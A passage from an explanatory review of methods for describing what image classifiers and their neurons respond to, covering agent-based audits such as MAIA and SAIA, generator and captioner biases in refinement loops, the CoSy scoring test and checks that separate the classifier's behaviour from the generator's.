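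MAIA can also look for cases where a classifier does poorly within a known class, using the class probability instead of a neuron's activation. The researchers gave it the names of several ImageNet classes and asked it to find settings in which the classifier was less confident. They call the test exploratory, report only examples, and note that MAIA found only broad categories of failure.

### Making an agent check its conclusion

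Agents tend to settle on an idea too early. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needs a person to guard against confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from too few images. SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, tries to avoid these mistakes by checking its conclusions on new images.

In one case, SAIA concluded that a classifier recognises teddy bears better in educational settings. To test this, a separate copy of the language model wrote prompts for teddy bears in such settings and elsewhere, an image generator produced both sets of pictures, and the program compared the classifier's average scores. Pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its conclusion. SAIA can run up to ten rounds of experiments but usually stops after two to four.

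The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted weaknesses. Each model combines an object detector with a program that checks for an attribute. For example, a bird detector that depends on beaches gives its full score to a bird on a beach and a reduced score to a bird elsewhere. The 18 kinds of dependence include colour, material, background, and the age or sex of a person in the picture.

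SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better than the conclusions of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools, and better than those of the best of ten such agents. This measure somewhat favours SAIA, because SAIA's internal check is nearly the same test. In a more independent comparison, GPT-4 was given the true description and two candidates. When the dependence was strong, it chose SAIA's candidate about 60% of the time, which is a modest improvement.

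SAIA did worse when a planted preference ran against common expectations, as with an apron detector that scores higher when the wearer is a man. The researchers suspect that the language model's assumptions limit the hypotheses it generates. This matters for audits because developers are least likely to have already checked for surprising weaknesses.

Ten further models depended on two attributes. Five gave a full score only if both were present, for example if a bench was wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of these five. The other five gave a full score if either attribute was present, and SAIA found both in only one. The MAIA-style agent never found both. The researchers think an agent stops looking once it has found one attribute that works. The refinement loop has the same difficulty with a class that contains both aeroplanes and dogs. Ten models is a very small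 sample, but a real class may well have several weaknesses, and a report that identifies only one could give false reassurance about the rest.

Planted weaknesses are also easier to find than many real ones. Whoever built the models had to describe each weakness in words, so a correct description exists. A trained network may instead depend on a texture or layout that has no short name.

On real models, SAIA found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom around them and scientists by a traditional laboratory. YOLOv8, which was tested for its use in driving, gave pedestrians higher scores when there was a crosswalk. If this also holds on real streets, the detector would be less reliable for people who cross elsewhere. These results come from generated pictures, so the natural next step would be to compare its scores on photographs of pedestrians with and without a crosswalk.

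*AnyBottle* (2026) includes a MAIA-style agent that labels the visual concepts inside a network, with a shorter set of instructions for models that run on local computers. The instructions recommend small experiments of one to three prompts or edits, and tell the agent to finish when it is confident. If it hasn't finished after 25 rounds, it gets another prompt telling it to conclude. Confidence is a weaker reason to stop than a test like SAIA's, because an agent could be confident after finding only one of two attributes.

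## Does the description reflect the classifier or the generator?

Methods that generate their own test pictures depend on several models besides the one under inspection. In the refinement loop, a person chooses the first word, a generator draws it, a captioner describes the pictures that the target classifier assigns to the class, and a language model shortens the captions. The classifier contributes only a label for each picture. Any detail in the final description may therefore come from the person or one of the other models, and a detail that matters to the classifier can be lost.

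### One class from start to finish

Imagine an undocumented classifier that sorts pictures of kitchenware. The class under study is for stove-top kettles of any colour, and electric kettles have a separate class.

The investigator starts with the word "kitchen". Most of the pictures show whole rooms, and the few that the classifier assigns to the target class have a kettle on a gas stove in the foreground. Kettles over campfires never appear because "kitchen" excludes them, and the next descriptions all mention a kitchen or a stove. An ambiguous first word can cause larger errors. Wiles and colleagues give the example of "walking stick", which can mean a cane or an insect.

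The generator also has biases. Suppose 70% of the kettles it draws are red and 98% are stove-top kettles. Even if the classifier ignores colour, most of the images it assigns to the class will show a red kettle.

The captioner calls some of the kettles "teapots". If the classifier has a separate class for teapots, the next pictures miss the target class and the wrong word soon disappears from the description. If it has no such class, it may well classify real teapots as kettles, because it has to assign every picture to some class. The loop then has no signal that the word is wrong.

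The language model shortens captions such as "a red teapot on a gas stove" and "a red kettle in a modern kitchen" to "kettle". This correctly removes the colour and the kitchen, but it also removes the difference between stove-top and electric kettles, which is the only thing that separates this class from its neighbour.

The loop tests shortened descriptions, but that doesn't help here. If 98% of the generator's pictures of a "kettle" show stove-top kettles, and the classifier accepts 96% of stove-top kettles and 2% of electric ones, then "stove-top kettle" has a relevance of 0.96. "Kettle" has a relevance of 0.98 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 0.94. With 20 pictures for each description, the investigator can't detect the difference. The final answer is "kettle", because the generator hardly ever drew the electric kettles that would have exposed the mistake.

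### Captioning the misses as well

A short calculation shows how the generator's habits mix with the classifier's preferences. Suppose a share g of the generated pictures has some feature, such as a red kettle. The classifier accepts a share a of the pictures with the feature and a share b of those without it. Among the pictures that hit the class, the share with the feature is

s = g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·b)

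If the classifier ignores the feature, a equals b, and s equals g. The hits then simply repeat the generator's habit. The investigator can isolate the classifier's part by comparing the odds of the feature among the hits with its odds among all the pictures:

a / b = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [g / (1 − g)]

This table applies the formula to 200 pictures of kettles and two imaginary classifiers.

| | All pictures | Hits if the classifier ignores colour | Hits if the classifier prefers red |
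|---|---|---|---|
| Red kettles | 140 | 133 | 133 |
| Other colours | 60 | 57 | 18 |
| Share that is red | 70% | 70% | 88% |
| a / b | | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Most of the hits are red kettles in both cases, so both sets of captions would mention red. Only the ratio a / b distinguishes the two classifiers, and to compute it the investigator needs to know how many of the misses were red. Zhang and colleagues caption only the hits, so their loop discards this information. Captioning some of the misses would take little extra work, since it requires no new pictures or queries.

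A high ratio shows that red is associated with success, but not that red causes it, because the red kettles might also have a different shape. The comparison also needs some misses and enough pictures without the feature. In the last round of the search for CIFAR-10's "automobile" class, every picture hit, so the investigator would have had to use an earlier round.

### Measured habits of generators

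Real generators have biases as strong as the invented one. Wiles and colleagues looked through 100 of Imagen's pictures of crayfish and found that 9 showed a blue one. In nature, an estimated one crayfish in 10,000 turns blue. Because the sample is small, the true share of Imagen's pictures could plausibly be as low as about 4%, but that is still 400 times the natural rate.

A habit like this could easily end up in a description. A captioner would probably mention such an unusual colour, and each caption can start a new branch of the search. If the classifier ignores colour, "blue crayfish" still gets a high relevance, so the search keeps that branch.

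Drawing the wrong object altogether is less common. The researchers generated ten pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes and checked all 2,000. In 1.45% of them, the object belonged to the wrong WordNet family, such as a maraca instead of an ocarina. Both are musical instruments, but only the ocarina is a wind instrument. Counting every picture that didn't show the requested class as an error raises the rate to 3.95%. The higher figure is more relevant to an investigator who wants the exact name of a narrow class.

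The errors behind these averages are spread unevenly across classes, and only one class, "porcupine", came out systematically wrong. A generator with a low average error rate can therefore still make the loop fail completely on a particular class, and an investigator who doesn't know the class can't check it against a list of those the generator gets wrong.

The generator also makes more mistakes when prompts are more complicated. A prompt for a salt shaker with a lemon slice on its side produced a picture with a lemon but no visible salt shaker. A prompt for a ladybug in a plastic bag produced a picture that didn't look like a realistic photograph. The generator rarely draws unlikely scenes unless the prompt describes them. ImageNet's training set includes a photograph of a lawnmower falling from the sky, which the prompt "a realistic photograph of a lawnmower" would almost never produce.

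Generated pictures also tend to be unusually typical, which may be why the classifier that Wiles and colleagues tested made so few errors on them. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) compared generated pictures with photographs of the same 50 classes in each of four ImageNet classifiers. They found a smaller effect in the same direction. The output for the right class was usually slightly higher for the generated pictures, though the two sets of outputs largely overlapped. Typical pictures make a class easy to find but reveal little about its boundaries.

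Generators also differ in how much their pictures vary. Kopf and colleagues generated 50 pictures of each of 50 ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion XL and with Stable Cascade, another open generator. They measured the similarity between pictures of the same class by the cosine between their CLIP embeddings. With the prompt "photo of" and the class name, the average cosine was 0.84 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.92 for Stable Cascade. Asking for a realistic close-up raised the averages to 0.89 and 0.94. An investigator who wants variety would do better with Stable Diffusion XL and a plain prompt.

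The same study casts some doubt on how *Domain Bridge* rewards general descriptions. Zhang and colleagues assume that a general word like "bird" produces more varied pictures than a specific one. Kopf and colleagues generated pictures for "ladybug", "pug" and all the broader WordNet categories above them, up to "entity", and found no correlation between how broad a word was and how much its pictures varied. They suspect the generator's settings matter more. They used only two starting words, and *Domain Bridge* compares pictures with the text instead of with each other. Still, if the result holds generally, the cosine term may not favour general descriptions as intended.

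Wiles and colleagues' figures are for generators from 2022. Newer ones follow prompts more accurately, so they probably draw the wrong object less often. Their habits may not be weaker, though, because Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer generators draw a narrower range of pictures from a class name. In the loop, a newer generator could therefore be better at drawing what a caption describes but worse at introducing things that no caption has mentioned yet.

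Wiles and colleagues suggest that for specialised subjects, the generator may need further training on pictures from the subject. An investigator can't do this at the start, because they don't yet know the subject. But it could help with the chest X-ray classifier from *Domain Bridge*, where the loop identified the kind of picture and then got stuck. At that point, the investigator could train the generator on public X-rays and continue the search.

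### What gets lost in words

A caption can be accurate and still omit what the classifier responded to. The caption for one generated crayfish that the classifier mistook for a chainlink fence described it as very detailed, orange and facing the camera, with two antennae. Wiles and colleagues write that the reason for the mistake is obvious to a person looking at the picture but hard to put in a short caption. New pictures generated from this caption would probably show ordinary orange crayfish, and the classifier would no longer make the error.

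Captioners can also add words that don't describe the image. Two of the three "automobile" captions in *Domain Bridge* start with "arafed", which isn't an English word. GPT-4's one-word summary, "car", omits it. But Zhang and colleagues also print a longer GPT-4 summary, which attributes to the pictures artistic inspirations "from classic painters to contemporary digital artists". GPT-4 received only the captions, which list artists' names, so it had no way to detect that the painters had little to do with the cars.

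The choice of vocabulary seems to matter less for objects than for other features. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) developed Describe-and-Dissect, a method that describes single neurons in words. They tried it with captions from BLIP and with single words from a list of the 20,000 most common English words. For the outputs of an ImageNet classifier, the two sets of descriptions were almost equally similar to the class names (0.459 and 0.447 on one measure). In the middle layers, where neurons often respond to patterns or settings, they found single words much too limited. An investigator can expect similar trouble with a class that depends on a texture or a layout.

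Soups, whose ingredients the captioner listed instead of their names, are an exception among objects. There the vocabulary did matter.

### Scoring a description with generated pictures

Comparing descriptions with human annotations doesn't solve these problems. Bai and colleagues tested descriptions against a public set of human annotations of neurons, and found that describing every neuron with the single word "depictions" matched the annotations better than any real method did. A test based on the network's own responses avoids this problem.

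CoSy is such a test. It assumes that if a description of a neuron is right, pictures of what it describes should activate the neuron strongly. It works as follows:

1. Generate pictures from the description. In the main tests, the prompt was "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the description.
2. Record how strongly the neuron responds to each picture.
3. Record its responses to a control set of ordinary photographs, such as ImageNet's validation set.
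4. Compare the two sets of responses.

Kopf and colleagues compare them in two ways. The AUC is the share of all pairs of one generated picture and one control photograph in which the generated picture gets the stronger response. It is 1 if every generated picture beats every control photograph, and about 0.5 if the description is no better than chance. The mean activation difference (MAD) is

MAD = (mean response to generated pictures − mean response to controls) / standard deviation of responses to controls

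To check these scores, the researchers used the outputs of four ImageNet classifiers, where the correct description of each output is its class name. They compared the scores of the true names with the scores of randomly chosen names.

| Classifier | AUC, true name | AUC, random name | MAD, true name | MAD, random name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
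| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The random names did not score well above 0.5, as they would have if the outputs responded to something all generated pictures share, such as smooth textures. A high score is therefore unlikely to come just from the pictures being synthetic. This result applies to outputs for everyday objects, and neurons inside the network might behave differently.

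The test is also easy, because a random ImageNet class is usually unrelated to the correct one, so it doesn't show that the score could distinguish "kettle" from "stove-top kettle". Like relevance, the score can't show whether a description is too narrow.

The choice of generator made little difference to how realistic the pictures were. With the close-up prompt, the average CLIP similarity between generated pictures and real photographs of the same class was 0.72 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.69 for Stable Cascade. Asking for a painting lowered both to 0.64. The random seed also had little effect. Across ten seeds and six classes, the average AUC was 0.998, with a standard deviation of less than 0.001. The six classes were clear objects, such as a beer bottle and a china cabinet, so the scores had little room to vary.

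The researchers then graded several methods' descriptions of neurons in the second-to-last layer of six networks. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which choose their descriptions from lists of words or labels, had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN, which writes free text, scored between 0.44 and 0.65, close to guessing. But some of MILAN's descriptions were phrases like "white areas", which are hard for a generator to draw, so the description could get a low score even if the neuron did respond to white areas.

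A different test suggests that MILAN is not this bad. Bai and colleagues asked people to rate descriptions of neurons in a ResNet-50 from 1 to 5. MILAN averaged 3.21 and CLIP-Dissect 3.67, a much smaller gap than between their AUCs of 0.44 and 0.95 for a ResNet-50 in CoSy. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different layers and measures, but it fits the idea that part of MILAN's low score comes from the generator. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but argue that a description should be easy for people to understand regardless.

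Researchers now also use CoSy to evaluate methods that generate images while searching for a description. One is *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to improve its descriptions of neurons step by step. If the search and the test use the same generator, the generator's biases help the description both when it is chosen and when it is scored. An independent test would use a different generator or photographs.

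### Choosing among candidate descriptions

Describe-and-Dissect uses generated images to choose a description of a neuron. It collects the images that activate the neuron most, captions them with BLIP, and prompts GPT-3.5 Turbo for five descriptions of what the captions have in common. Stable Diffusion generates ten images for each description, and the program ranks all 50 by how strongly they activate the neuron.

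A candidate scores well if its five best pictures rank high. The program also multiplies this score by the CLIP similarity between the candidate's pictures and the images that originally activated the neuron. This helps protect against the generator's mistakes, because a candidate loses points if its pictures activate the neuron but look nothing like the original images.

Choosing this way can recover detail lost in a summary. For one neuron, the language model's first suggestion was about "visual elements", which could describe any picture. Based on the generated pictures, the program chose "colorful festive settings" instead.

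The average benefit was small, however. Bai and colleagues asked people to rate descriptions of 200 neurons, and the average rating was 3.97 out of 5 with this step and 3.84 without it. If these ratings varied as much as those in the main study, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 0.08, so the gain could be partly due to chance. There was no gain in the earliest of the four layers, where the candidates may have been too similar for the choice to matter.

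The ratings also have a weakness that Kopf and colleagues point out in studies of this kind. Raters judge whether the description fits the images that activate a neuron most, but they never see how the neuron responds to other images.

A neuron's description can be convincing but meaningless, as in a test on a network that sorts satellite images into ten kinds of land cover, such as forest and highway. Describe-and-Dissect described 41.65% of the neurons in one layer as responding to "fishing". Removing all of these neurons did not change the accuracy for any kind of land cover, so the researchers conclude that the neurons are irrelevant to the task. The neurons may hardly respond to satellite images at all, and the description could come from the ordinary photographs the researchers had added to the test images.

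Other neurons in the same layer were described as "pink" or "purple", which sounds just as odd for land cover. Removing these neurons reduced the average accuracy from 95.26% to 24.33%. No one could have known from the descriptions alone which group mattered. An investigator with only black-box access can't remove neurons, so they have to test the description with new pictures.

### Do synthetic images help people predict a network?

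A description or a picture is useful if it helps someone predict what the network will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants studied a few reference images for a part of an ImageNet network, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate that part more strongly.

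The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images from activation maximisation. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. With only one reference image, they were right 73% of the time with a photograph and 65% with a synthetic image.

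Synthetic images therefore helped, but in the main test people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs. Experience with neural networks made no clear difference. The reference photographs had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the photographs participants had to judge. The test used the photographs with the strongest and weakest responses, so responses to ordinary photographs would be harder to predict with either kind of reference image.

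*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compared how networks process synthetic images and photographs. Two photographs of cats should activate many of the same units, because both show paws and whiskers. If a synthetic image for the "cat" output shows the features the network uses to recognise real cats, it should activate these units too. But synthetic images from activation maximisation took largely different paths through the networks tested than photographs did. The paper also proved that such images can be a reliable guide only for someone who already knows a lot about the network.

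Neither study used images from a diffusion model, so their figures don't apply directly to such images. Activation maximisation adjusts the pixels to suit the target network, whereas Stable Diffusion generates the same kettle whichever classifier is being tested. In CoSy's comparison, responses to photographs and diffusion images largely overlapped, which supports this distinction.

However, CoSy measured only the final outputs, and different paths through the network can produce similar outputs. Repeating Geirhos and colleagues' test with diffusion images could settle this, and would require only generated images and photographs of the same classes. Until then, the warning probably applies most to methods like DiffExplainer, which use gradients to adjust what a diffusion model generates, and least to searches that use only labels.

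Photographs may well have a smaller advantage here too, since ImageNet photographs also worked better than Stable Diffusion's pictures in most of ProbeLog's tests.

### Checks that separate the explanations

A developer can also train a classifier so that searches like these return a misleading domain. The checks below are mainly for honest mistakes, and each addresses a different one.

The simplest check is to repeat the search from an unrelated first word. If "kitchen" and "camping" both lead to stove-top kettles, the result doesn't depend on the first word. The search on the scene classifier in *Domain Bridge* passed this check.

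A **second generator** can show that a result isn't peculiar to the first. The investigator uses it to generate new pictures from the final description, then measures relevance again. In the kettle example, a generator that produces more electric kettles would lower the relevance of "kettle" and show that the description is too broad. Agreement between generators is weaker evidence than disagreement, because most generators were trained on pictures from the web and may share biases. People probably post photographs of blue crayfish because they are rare, so any generator trained on the web might produce too many of them.

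**Real photographs** rule out mistakes that come from the way generators draw. Few are needed if the effect is large. Given 50 photographs of stove-top kettles and 50 of electric ones, the classifier in the example should accept about 48 of the stove-top kettles and one of the electric ones. Real photographs are much less useful for rare errors, as Wiles and colleagues found with those they collected from the web. Search engine results are also biased, and they may include only a few suitable pictures of an unusual combination, such as a kettle in the snow.

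**Changing one feature** tests whether it affects the classifier's label or merely occurs alongside a feature that does. An investigator could take a picture of a red kettle, recolour it silver, and submit both versions to the classifier. If the label stays the same for nearly all of 50 such pairs, "red" doesn't belong in the description.

Changing a word in the prompt, as Wiles and colleagues do, is easier than editing a picture, but it produces a new picture in which other things may have changed. A person should look at the results, as the missing salt shaker shows. Otherwise, an investigator could conclude that lemon slices confuse the classifier, when the picture had no salt shaker to recognise.

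None of these checks shows how often the whole procedure goes wrong. To estimate that, the investigator can run it on a classifier whose classes are known and that is as similar as possible to the unknown one. The bean-leaf model is a good candidate for this test because the photographs it was probably trained on are public. An investigator could train a new classifier on them and run the loop with the same generator, captioner and settings. If the loop returns "leaf" for all three known classes, then getting "leaf" for the unknown model is no evidence that it isn't a disease classifier. If the loop identifies the diseases, a result of "leaf" for the unknown model is much more informative.

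Another useful test would be to run the loop on a classifier that has no meaningful classes, such as one trained on pictures with randomly shuffled labels. The neurons called "fishing" suggest that the captioner and the language model might still produce a sensible description. The relevance scores would then show how high a score can get without a meaningful class.
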